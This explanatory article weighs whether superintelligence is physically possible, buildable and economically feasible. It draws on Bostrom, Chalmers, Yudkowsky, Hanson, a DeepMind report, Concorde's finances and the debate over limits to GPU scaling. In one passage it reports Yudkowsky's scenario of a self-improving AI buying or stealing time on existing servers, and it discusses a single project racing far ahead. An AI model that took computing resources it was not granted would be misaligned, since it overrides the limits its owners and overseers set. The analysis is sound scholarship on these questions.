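# Is superintelligence economically feasible and achievable by engineering?

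## What would make superintelligence feasible

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all intellectual tasks. It would come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a typical person across most intellectual tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that within about a decade AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. That has made an older question more pressing, namely whether anyone could build superintelligence and whether anyone would pay for it.

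### How high the bar is

Most discussions still start from the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", whether the task calls for originality in science, good judgement or skill with people. It could run on anything, including a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a dish, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although both can do things that no individual can, neither is an intellect and a single brain beats them at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

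Genewein and colleagues set a much harder test. Their superintelligence has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it has to finish in roughly a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because, with newer tools and enough time, they could in theory build a superintelligence themselves and give it the problem, and then no machine could ever outperform them. The same researchers define AGI as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, are each superhuman in only one field, so they count as neither AGI nor superintelligence.

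Arguments can easily slip from Bostrom's standard to the DeepMind one, which is much higher. A machine that outclassed every individual scientist might still achieve less than a research field of 30,000 people. But Genewein and colleagues allow millions of copies of a system working in parallel to count as one superintelligence. If copies cooperate well, a machine that meets Bostrom's standard could perhaps meet theirs if enough copies of it ran at once, and closing the gap would then be a matter of buying enough hardware.

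The US government also uses the term in a sense that has no bearing on feasibility. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order of 29 September, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law defines as AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI".

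### Possible, buildable, worth the money

People who call superintelligence feasible may be making any of three claims, and they often run them together.

The weakest requirement is that physics permits it. The existence of brains is strong evidence that physics permits machines with human-level intelligence, unless brains do something that no machine can reproduce. There is certainly a ceiling somewhere above human level. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, by definition gets the highest possible score on one formal measure of general intelligence, but no computer of any size can run it exactly. Superintelligence in either of the senses above is below that ceiling, so the impossibility of running AIXI exactly is not evidence against it.

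Superintelligence is achievable by engineering if people, or their machines, could acquire the materials, designs and skills to build it. This is a stronger claim than physical possibility and does not follow from it. A living human brain is physically possible, but no engineer can assemble one.

The strongest claim is that superintelligence is economically feasible, meaning that someone can afford it and that it is worth at least what it costs to build and run. This claim involves three separate tests.

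- **Funding.** Can any company, state or alliance raise the money to build it at all?
- **Payback.** Does it earn back what its builders spent, with a return that satisfies whoever lent the money?
- **Price against people.** Does it do a given piece of work for less than people charge for the same work?

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. With hypothetical but reasonable numbers for the DeepMind test, 20,000 experts at $200,000 a year each would cost $40 billion over ten years. A machine that solved their problem for $10 billion would cost a quarter as much. But if the solution were worth only $1 billion, the machine would still lose $9 billion, and nobody would have hired the experts either. For problems that no number of people could solve, there is no wage bill to compare with, so the only test is whether a buyer values the answer at more than it cost.

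### Concorde

Supersonic passenger flight shows that a technology can be physically possible, and even built, without being worth its cost. Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner, was an engineering success that carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in just over three hours, and the British fleet alone carried more than 2.5 million people at supersonic speed, according to British Airways' *Concorde announcement* (2003).

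Concorde lost money even before counting development. According to the government's figures in Hansard (1981), the official record of the British Parliament, development cost the British and French manufacturers £1,126 million. Production cost the British firms another £368 million, against receipts of £147 million, and the French firms 3,386 million francs, against receipts of 1,552 million. The British firms therefore recovered about 40% of their production costs and the French firms about 46%, leaving nothing towards development. By the end of 1980, the net cost to British public funds alone was £849 million. Five of the aircraft found no buyer, and the two governments handed them to their national airlines for a token franc or pound, according to *Concorde History*, a page on the aviation site Aerospaceweb.

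Concorde therefore passed the funding test, because two governments were willing to pay for it, but failed the payback test. It also did badly against its competition, which was slower airliners rather than people. A round trip on Concorde between New York and London or Paris cost $4,000 to $5,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASP's Cost to Soar Beyond SST*. A full Boeing 747 used about a third as much fuel per passenger as Concorde over the same distance.

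A project that is a terrible investment for its builders can still be a decent business for whoever inherits it. Once taxpayers had paid for Concorde's development and most of its production, British Airways made an operating profit on its Concordes for much of the next two decades. It retired them when passenger revenue was falling and maintenance costs were rising.

Funding is enough to bring a technology into existence even if it never makes a profit, so showing that superintelligence would be unprofitable doesn't show that it won't exist. One that only a government could afford would still be a superintelligence. It would also be easier to copy than Concorde. Each additional Concorde took a factory, metal and engines, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can duplicate exactly, and the copy needs only a computer to run on.

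### The units

The rest of the debate uses a small stock of measures.

A **FLOP** is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.5. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. According to Bostrom, the fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^17 in a full day. The US government had ordered a machine twice as fast for $94 million.

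A **joule** is a unit of energy, and a **watt** is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. A 10-watt light bulb uses 36,000 joules in an hour. For computers, the useful measure is operations per joule. An imaginary chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts does 10^12 FLOP per joule. Data centres need so many chips that their operators measure power in megawatts, or millions of watts. The aircraft company Boom Supersonic is developing a 42-megawatt turbine for AI data centres, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). One such turbine could power about 42,000 of the imaginary chips if cooling took no electricity.

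**Training** is the computation that makes a model, and **inference** is the computation that runs it to produce each answer. Suppose training costs $100 million and each answer costs another cent. If users ask for a million answers, the average cost per answer, including training, is $100.01. If they ask for 100 billion, it is 1.1 cents. One person can therefore reasonably call a model very expensive while another calls the same model nearly free.

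The same arithmetic applies to any business with a large **fixed cost**, which the owner pays regardless of how much customers use the product, and a **running cost**, which grows with use. Concorde's development cost, spread over the 16 production aircraft, came to about £70 million each, on top of roughly £41 million to build each one. If the manufacturers had sold the 350 they once hoped to sell, the development cost per aircraft would have been about £3 million. Training is a fixed cost. Inference is only partly a running cost, because it uses electricity by the hour but also needs chips and buildings bought in advance. Accountants call money spent on such long-lived assets capital spending.

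**Effective compute** is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If programmers find a way to get the same result with half the operations, 1,000 chips can do what 2,000 did before, so effective compute doubles without any new hardware. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 (more computation per dollar of hardware), 2.5 (more dollars) and 3 (better algorithms), then round down. The 2.5 reflects higher spending, so only the other two factors reduce the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work. Their product is 4.5, and the researchers cautiously assume that this cost falls by a factor of 4 each year.

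### Feasible is not the same as soon

None of the three claims contains a date. Bostrom wrote that even if we assume people want something, a study of its physical feasibility "will still not tell us when it will happen". He also forecast superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but he argued for that separately, using assumptions about chips and neuroscience. If there is no superintelligence by 2034, his forecast will have been wrong, but the case for feasibility will be largely unchanged.

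Aviation again shows how long the wait can be. Concorde first flew in 1969. In 2026, National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* still placed the next supersonic airliners "on the horizon". That October, Scott Kirby, the head of United Airlines, said of Boom's planned date for its airliner, "It's not going to happen in '29."

Whether superintelligence is economically feasible depends partly on timing. An investor who wants 10 percent a year values a dollar that will arrive in thirty years at about 6 cents today, so a superintelligence that eventually repays its builders may still be a poor investment. Prices also change over time. If they fall fourfold each year, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues offer this as an extrapolation, and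 it covers only work that today's systems can already do. More advanced systems may need far more computation, which would cancel some or all of the saving. Even so, anyone who says that superintelligence costs too much should say in which year, because costs change over time and physical limits do not.

Four answers to the whole question have serious defenders:

- Engineers can build superintelligence at an acceptable cost, as Bostrom argued on the grounds that hardware would catch up with the brain and researchers could borrow the brain's methods.
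- Computer hardware cannot get there, because chips will reach limits of energy and physics before they can support a mind of that kind.
- Difficulty and bottlenecks will stop it, because each further step in intelligence is harder to find than the last, or because something other than computation runs short.
- People could build it but it would not pay, because it would cost more than it earned, or more than people charge for the same work.

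## The case that it can be built at an acceptable cost

Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers have given the fullest arguments that people can build superintelligence. The complete case needs five premises, and they are claims of different kinds:

1. Brains exist, so physics permits general intelligence (physics).
2. Evolution made brains without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, can make something equivalent (engineering).
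3. Human intelligence stopped where it did because of small skulls, limited food and slow neurons, and not because it had reached a ceiling (physics).
4. Machines can escape those limits (engineering).
5. Somebody can afford such a machine, and it is worth at least what it costs (cost).

Both philosophers argue in some detail for everything except the premise about cost.

### Brains and evolution

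In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues from the existence of brains that human-level AI can be built, which he calls the emulation argument. A brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating it closely enough to reproduce roughly what it would do. An emulated human brain would be about as intelligent as a human. Human-level AI will therefore arrive unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it. Chalmers allows centuries for this.

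The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since the argument for superintelligence doesn't require an ordinary computer. If Penrose were right, superintelligence could still be possible, but today's data centres would contain the wrong kind of machine, and we couldn't use falling chip prices to estimate its cost. Bostrom considers it implausible that quantum effects matter here and assumes they don't.

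Whether a machine has a mind hardly matters for feasibility. Another philosopher, John Searle, has argued that even a perfect simulation of a brain might not have one. But Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system does, and a company that buys a new drug gets the same drug whether or not the machine that designed it understood anything. It would matter much more if something non-physical drove human thought. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

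Chalmers uses evolution to argue that people can build human-level intelligence, which physical possibility alone doesn't show. Evolution produced it without being intelligent, and engineers can plan, so they should be able to do it much faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that evolution uses only mutation, recombination and selection, so in principle a designer needs very little sophistication to produce a human-level mind.

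A process as unsophisticated as natural selection, however, needs an astronomical number of attempts. Yudkowsky quotes an estimate that natural selection went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. Even if a computer could test an organism with a single operation, a machine doing 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 30,000 years to test 10^30 of them. So the evolutionary argument works only if engineers find shortcuts, as they often have in other fields. Wheeled vehicles outrun cheetahs, for example, and people developed them in a tiny fraction of the time evolution took to produce the cheetah.

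Evolution may also have been extraordinarily lucky. Nobody is around to notice the planets where intelligence never evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is little evidence of how hard it was. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, responds with an analogy. Lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed by luck will have opened the locks at times scattered across the five hours, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. By the same reasoning, extremely unlikely steps in evolution should lie far apart in Earth's history. The 50 million years between mouse-like ancestors and people is probably too short to contain one. Any such step most likely came earlier, so AI researchers needn't expect a hidden barrier of that kind between mouse-level and human-level intelligence.

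Engineers would still need to know what to program. In 1998, Bostrom proposed copying the way the brain learns, and he argued that there wasn't much to copy. The neocortex, which does most high-level processing, looks remarkably similar throughout, and one part can take over another's work. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it became sensitive to visual features. Braille readers who went blind early in life can use the part of the cortex that normally handles vision to process touch. If the same tissue can learn almost anything, a few learning rules, a suitable starting structure and a stream of sensory data might be enough. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know the basic principles by about 2012.

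Bostrom correctly expected progress to come from learning, but he was wrong about the method. He thought that backpropagation, which adjusts the connections in an artificial network by tracing its errors backwards, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest models. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

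Events since then have supported the engineering premise more than he expected. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check, and have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also report fairly broad agreement that today's basic approach won't reach AGI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

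### Beyond the human level

Chalmers argues that whether AI progresses past human level depends on the method used to reach that level. He calls a method extendible if developers can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation isn't extendible by itself either, because a perfect emulation is only as intelligent as the original brain. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible at all, some learning or evolutionary method should be able to produce it.

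He also thinks people are unlikely to be near the ceiling already, since it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached it. Human brains may instead have stopped growing because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and the body has to feed the brain. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the ceiling is far above us, because physics would permit minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves.

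Chalmers's argument that machines could go from slightly above human level to far above it depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 25th is about eleven times as intelligent as the humans who designed the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the human starting point. Chalmers admits that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, and the philosopher David Thorstad and others doubt that rapid growth could last.

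Bostrom describes a way to surpass human level without a better design, by running a human-level program on faster computers. The program thinks twice as fast on a computer that is twice as fast. After a few doublings it becomes a "weak superintelligence", with about the abilities of a human brain but far more speed. It is doubtful whether this meets his own definition, which requires an intellect that is smarter, not just faster. Still, Chalmers notes that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

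### What machines have that brains lack

The usual figures for machines' advantages over brains come from a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), also included in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and electronic components can exchange them about two million times faster, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the book's third chapter. A machine can also have many more components because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull.

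Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be. If a signal must cross the system in five milliseconds, a system made of nerve fibres can be at most 60 centimetres across, while one that uses light could be 1,500 kilometres across. The other hardware advantages Bostrom lists are larger memory, greater reliability, longer life and better sensors.

These figures describe components, so they don't show how fast a whole digital mind would think. A processor that does one operation per cycle manages 2 × 10^9 operations per second. Bostrom's 1998 estimates for a whole brain run from 10^14 to 10^17, so matching one person would take between 50,000 and 50 million such processors. Real chips do many operations per cycle, so far fewer would be needed. But the ten-million-fold advantage leads to faster thought only once someone has bought enough hardware. In a survey of the advantages of digital minds,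 Sotala therefore counts hardware advantages only after a machine has roughly matched the brain's processing power and memory.

The software advantages that Bostrom lists for digital minds have more to do with convenience than with speed. Programmers can edit a digital mind, copy it, give all the copies the same goal, transfer memories directly between them and add abilities that no brain has. They can also undo a change if they dislike the result, which a brain surgeon can't do.

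Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, all of which grow as computers become more powerful:

- **Input and output.** Today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing.** More computation allows a system to reason faster or to follow more lines of thought at once, though perhaps with diminishing returns.
- **Memory.** Current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
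- **Freedom from particular hardware.** A system can move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- **Lossless copying.** Its owner can duplicate, pause and restore it along with everything it has learned.
- **Shared learning.** Similar systems can pool their experience, for example by averaging the changes that each one makes to its connections.

Digital computation also has disadvantages. Analogue computation, which works with continuously varying signals, could in principle use less energy. Digital machines also have to convert signals whenever they interact with the physical world.

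### Why copying changes the economics

Copying matters more for cost than any other item on either list. Society pays to train each human expert separately, and the millionth surgeon takes as many years to train as the first. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that once one AI excels in a field, others can load its program or its learned connections and immediately perform just as well.

If training a system costs F and running one copy for a year costs r, then N copies cost F/N + r each in the first year. Suppose F is $10 billion and r is $40,000. Each copy then costs a little over $10 million if there are 1,000 of them, but only $50,000 if there are a million. If educating a human specialist costs $300,000, educating a million of them costs $300 billion before they start work.

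But in this example no number of copies brings the cost below $40,000, because each one still needs chips and electricity. Copying helps most when a system is expensive to make and cheap to run, so it would help very little with a superintelligence that was ruinously expensive to run. There also has to be enough useful work for the millionth copy to do. Chalmers observes that computing products soon become obsolete. A developer that has to replace its model every year also has to pay for training every year.

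Copying also makes it easy to adjust the size of a workforce. A company could train one copy as a specialist, run thousands of duplicates during a busy week and switch them off afterwards without losing anything. Genewein and colleagues think a developer could probably run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. Training more human researchers takes years. The estimate of weeks holds only if the chips are available to buy, and they may not be if every developer wants them at once.

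### Where the cost goes unargued

All of this assumes that a trained original already exists, and Bostrom's 1998 paper never estimates what one would cost. In a section on demand, Bostrom predicts "enormous economic payoffs" at every step towards superintelligence. He argues that consumers want better medicines, entertainment and machines to do boring or dangerous jobs, that the computer industry has to keep up with competitors, and that there is a strong military motive. These are good reasons to expect spending, but they don't show that it will be profitable, because even an enormous payoff can be smaller than the cost. The paper has no estimate of revenue to compare with the cost of building or running the machine.

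The hardware prices he mentions show how much this could matter. In a 1998 postscript he describes an $85 million supercomputer that would perform 10^13 operations a second. At that price, matching the brain would have cost $850 million by his lower estimate, which a large company could have paid, and $850 billion by his upper one, which nobody would have paid.

Bostrom relied on falling prices to close that gap, and he was largely right. Computation per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, the $850 billion machine would cost around $10 million in 2026. This is the best evidence in either text for the cost premise, but it covers only the hardware to run one human-level mind at human speed. Training that mind, or building a far better one, could take much more computation.

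Bostrom recognised that the trend depended on money. In the late 1990s, a modern chip factory could already cost over $2 billion and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on microchip research. He warned that development could slow if funding levelled off. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expects human-level machines, and superintelligence shortly afterwards, assuming that scientific and technological progress continues. But that progress requires continued funding, so he is already assuming much of what the cost premise is supposed to establish.

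He has also been more cautious about timing than his 1998 abstract suggests. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had made the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it, and that he put the probability of its arriving by then below 50 percent.

Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run short of resources such as energy. He says that foreseeable energy supplies will probably be enough for many generations of machines more intelligent than people, and that something similar applies to financial resources, but he gives no figures for either.

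### What someone would have to buy

Other people who expect superintelligence disagree about what it mainly requires, and so about the size of the bill.

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought AI mainly needed cheap hardware. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he explains that AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, but by the 1990s many used personal computers costing a few thousand dollars. Budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper, so for decades researchers had only about a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Between 1993 and 1997, personal computers went from 10 million instructions per second to over 100 million, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 predicted human-level AI by 2030, also relied on computing power, but according to Chalmers his date depended on when engineers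 could emulate a whole brain.

Yudkowsky thinks that insight is scarcer than hardware. In his scenario, the first system that can keep improving itself does so by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on existing servers, without waiting for new chip factories. He guesses that such a system would need to be much better than the automated design programs of 2013, when he was writing, but could be well short of a sped-up version of the mathematician John von Neumann. He concedes that he may be wrong, and that machines below the level of a human computer scientist might contribute little without an unaffordable amount of computation.

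The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy of emulated brains. Once companies can turn computers into workers as skilled as people, they can expand their workforce as fast as they can buy computers. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's equations give a world economy that doubles every month to every year. The emulations are no smarter than the people they copy, so the model describes a very large supply of human-level labour and leaves open whether that labour would produce something smarter.

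In his 2014 book, Bostrom considers five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. He regards the first two as the strongest candidates and thinks a single project could end up far ahead of all the others. Much depends on how hard it is to make a system more intelligent, which he calls recalcitrance.

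Genewein and colleagues start from AGI and describe four routes to superintelligence, which could all be in use at once.

**Scaling** means using more computation, larger models and more data. It is the only route to superintelligence with a long enough record to extrapolate from. One argument is that millions or billions of human-level systems, all running very fast, would surely be a step beyond AGI even if none of them was a genius. On this view, the main uncertainty is whether the supply of chips, energy and money can keep growing for long enough.

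**New algorithms** could achieve more with each unit of computation or data. Nobody can forecast a breakthrough of this kind, so its cost can't be estimated.

Groups of AI systems could divide up work as companies and research institutes do. The head of an automated company could talk to every employee, which would remove many layers of management. It isn't clear how much near-identical systems would gain from working together, because human groups benefit greatly from their members' different skills.

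**Recursive self-improvement** could take forms other than an AI rewriting its own code. A system can also produce proofs, tools and training data for the next system to learn from. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in this way while its basic design stayed the same. Groups can also specialise and use the resources they save to grow. Any of these loops might accelerate dramatically or soon stop producing gains, and we have no precedent for predicting which.

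Few of these writers say who would pay, so the third column below is mostly inferred from what each account would need someone to buy.

| Account | Scarce input | Likely payer | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Cheap computation; for Kurzweil, also knowledge of the brain | Computer buyers in general, whose spending funds better chips | Getting brain-scale hardware down to a price researchers can afford |
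| Yudkowsky | Insight into algorithms | One research project, possibly a modest one | Finding a design that keeps improving itself |
| Hanson | Usable brain emulations and the computers to run them | Firms and investors across the economy | Making an emulation good enough to do paid work |
| Bostrom | Software; hardware becomes cheap by itself | Companies or states, perhaps one leading project | Reaching human level, after which he expects fast progress |
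| Genewein and colleagues | Computation, energy, data and investment | The largest AI companies, partly out of what they earn from AI | Keeping up growth through many more factors of ten |

So far, AI development has looked more like the accounts that predict large costs than like a modest project with a clever idea. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that what developers have spent doesn't show how little a better design would need. The threefold yearly gain from better algorithms gives him some support, but it has come mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

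### One project against the whole economy

Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated how large the winning project would be on a blog in 2008, and the debate later became a book. Hanson accepts that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he doesn't believe that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could suddenly overtake everyone else.

His reason is that he sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills. A system that innovates well in many fields probably needs thousands of good components, and improving them all is far more work than one team can do. Meanwhile, everyone else is trying to improve their own software, and they sell or share much of what they find. A project that keeps its discoveries secret stops its rivals from using them, but it gives up the income that would help it grow. If better software makes it easier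 to write better software, that helps the rest of the world too.

Yudkowsky restates the disagreement using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, progress dies out, and in Yudkowsky's version of that future people remain cheaper than machines for most skilled work. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and improvements take effect quickly, one project can get far ahead of everyone else.

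He replies to Hanson that a leader's advantage depends on whether its improvements spread. When he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that already existed elsewhere. But the ancestors of humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes couldn't cross from one species to the other. AI improvements might also fail to spread if projects keep them secret, or if their systems are too different to exchange parts. A large enough gain would give the leader an advantage even if improvements could spread. In his deliberately absurd example, a trick produces superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, so a competitor has no time to find it.

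The reply shows that one project could win under certain conditions, but not that those conditions are likely. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable" because open-source chess programs had improved faster as a result of their programmers sharing ideas, though he still expected a single leader. Genewein and colleagues expect that the work today's AI can do will become a standardised commodity with interchangeable suppliers. That supports Hanson on existing abilities, but a new discovery could still stay inside one company for a while.

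Hanson and Yudkowsky both think that people can build machines more capable than themselves. Their disagreement affects the cost premise because it changes who has to make a profit, and when. If Hanson is right, superintelligence would come from a long series of products made by many firms, and most of those products would have to pay for themselves along the way. If Yudkowsky is right, one project needs only enough money to build a system that can improve itself, even if the project has never made a profit.

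## The case that computer hardware cannot get there

Bostrom expected computers to keep getting cheaper until they caught up with the brain, and much of the case for superintelligence still relies on that trend. Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues that it is nearly over. Dettmers is a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who made his name with methods for running large models on less hardware. His argument has four steps:

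1. Computers have to move data as well as do arithmetic on it, and smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper much faster than they make movement cheaper.
2. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that engineers can add only once.
3. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to supply much of that growth, and now money has to.
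4. In December 2025, AI developers therefore had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

He still thinks AI is useful, and a month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text. His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work, and he expects robots to have little economic impact. But the hardware argument, if it is right, also applies to purely intellectual machines.

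### Why moving data costs so much

An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply anything by it. *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014), by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, is the classic comparison of the energy these two steps use. On the chips it described, multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one such number took about 5 picojoules from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, 50 from a larger memory on the same chip, and 650 or more from the separate memory chips that hold most of the data.

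Much of the difference is due to distance. To send a bit, a chip has to charge a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy and more time. Dettmers gives the example of caches, the small memories on a processor. The three usual levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is further away. Shrinking the transistors doesn't help much if the data still has to cross the whole chip. He says memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Engineers could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

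Nvidia's B200, a GPU announced in 2024, can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and read 8 trillion bytes a second from its main memory. Suppose it runs a model with 50 billion weights, at two bytes each, for a single user. To produce each word or part of a word, the GPU has to read all 100 billion bytes, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.04 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

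The usual remedy is to serve many people at once. If the chip reads each weight once for about 280 users, the reading takes as long as the arithmetic. This is why Dettmers says that running a large model efficiently requires a large user base. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each conversation, and users can't share those. He considers moving these results efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

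Brains have the same difficulty. In the human cortex, communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation, according to the title of a study cited in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026). The high energy use of communication doesn't rule out intelligence, but it makes some designs much better than others.

### Did chips peak in 2018?

Nvidia's specifications allow a rough test. The table covers 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits built specifically for the multiplications AI needs.

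| Chip | Announced | Operations per second | Power (watts) | Picojoules per operation | Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.25 × 10^14 | 300 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 400 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 700 | 0.7 | 3.35 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 8.0 |

Energy per operation fell more than fivefold in seven years, halving about every 2.9 years. Prices are harder to establish, but a V100 sold for roughly $10,000, and Nvidia's chief executive said a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. On those figures, a dollar bought 4.5 to 6 times as much arithmetic in 2024 as in 2017. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has estimated that the performance of leading AI chips improves by about 30% a year per dollar and 40% a year per watt. So performance per cost did not stop improving in 2018.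 But memory speed per dollar rose only two- to threefold between the V100 and the B200, and Dettmers thinks memory matters most.

His argument about one-off features is stronger. His list includes 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, fast memory stacked beside the processor, circuits that move blocks of data automatically, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) describes a GPU of that period that used about 40 picojoules per operation on 32-bit numbers. The B200 uses about 13 on its ordinary 32-bit circuits, only a threefold improvement, but about 0.11 with tensor cores and 4-bit numbers. Specialised circuits and shorter numbers therefore account for most of the 360-fold total gain. Since no number can be shorter than one bit, shortening them further can provide perhaps another factor of four.

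The threefold figure somewhat understates what chipmakers can do, because Nvidia has little reason to improve circuits that AI hardly uses. Six one-off features in less than a decade also look rather like a trend. Dettmers replies that the list is finished and that any further change to number formats will trade memory against speed. His opinion about formats deserves weight because he has done research on this question, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody will invent some other kind of feature.

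### Idle chips

Dan Fu, who leads the low-level GPU software team at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and inference often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest, and training with 4-bit numbers could add more. Fu also thinks that current models lag behind the available hardware, because the models of 2025 were trained on older chips and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had not yet had an effect.

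Using every chip perfectly would make training at most five times more productive. Genewein and colleagues report that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, so a fivefold gain would equal about 14 months of growth. That would be valuable, but it could happen only once. Inference has more room to improve, since raising utilization from 5% to 100% would be a twentyfold gain.

The problem Dettmers describes also partly explains the low utilisation, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data. The two researchers agree that the capacity is unused but disagree about whether programmers can exploit it. Programmers sometimes can, as with FlashAttention, a method Fu helped to develop. It computes exactly the same result as the standard version of a central step in language models, but splits the work into blocks small enough to keep in memory close to the arithmetic circuits.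 This made training GPT-2 up to three times faster. When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers still emphasised memory movement and Fu still emphasised unused capacity.

Even if Dettmers is entirely right about chips, he can't rule out further AI progress without also showing that algorithms will stall. Suppose each equal step in AI performance takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms triple effective compute every year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget and chips that never improve can still take a step about every two years.

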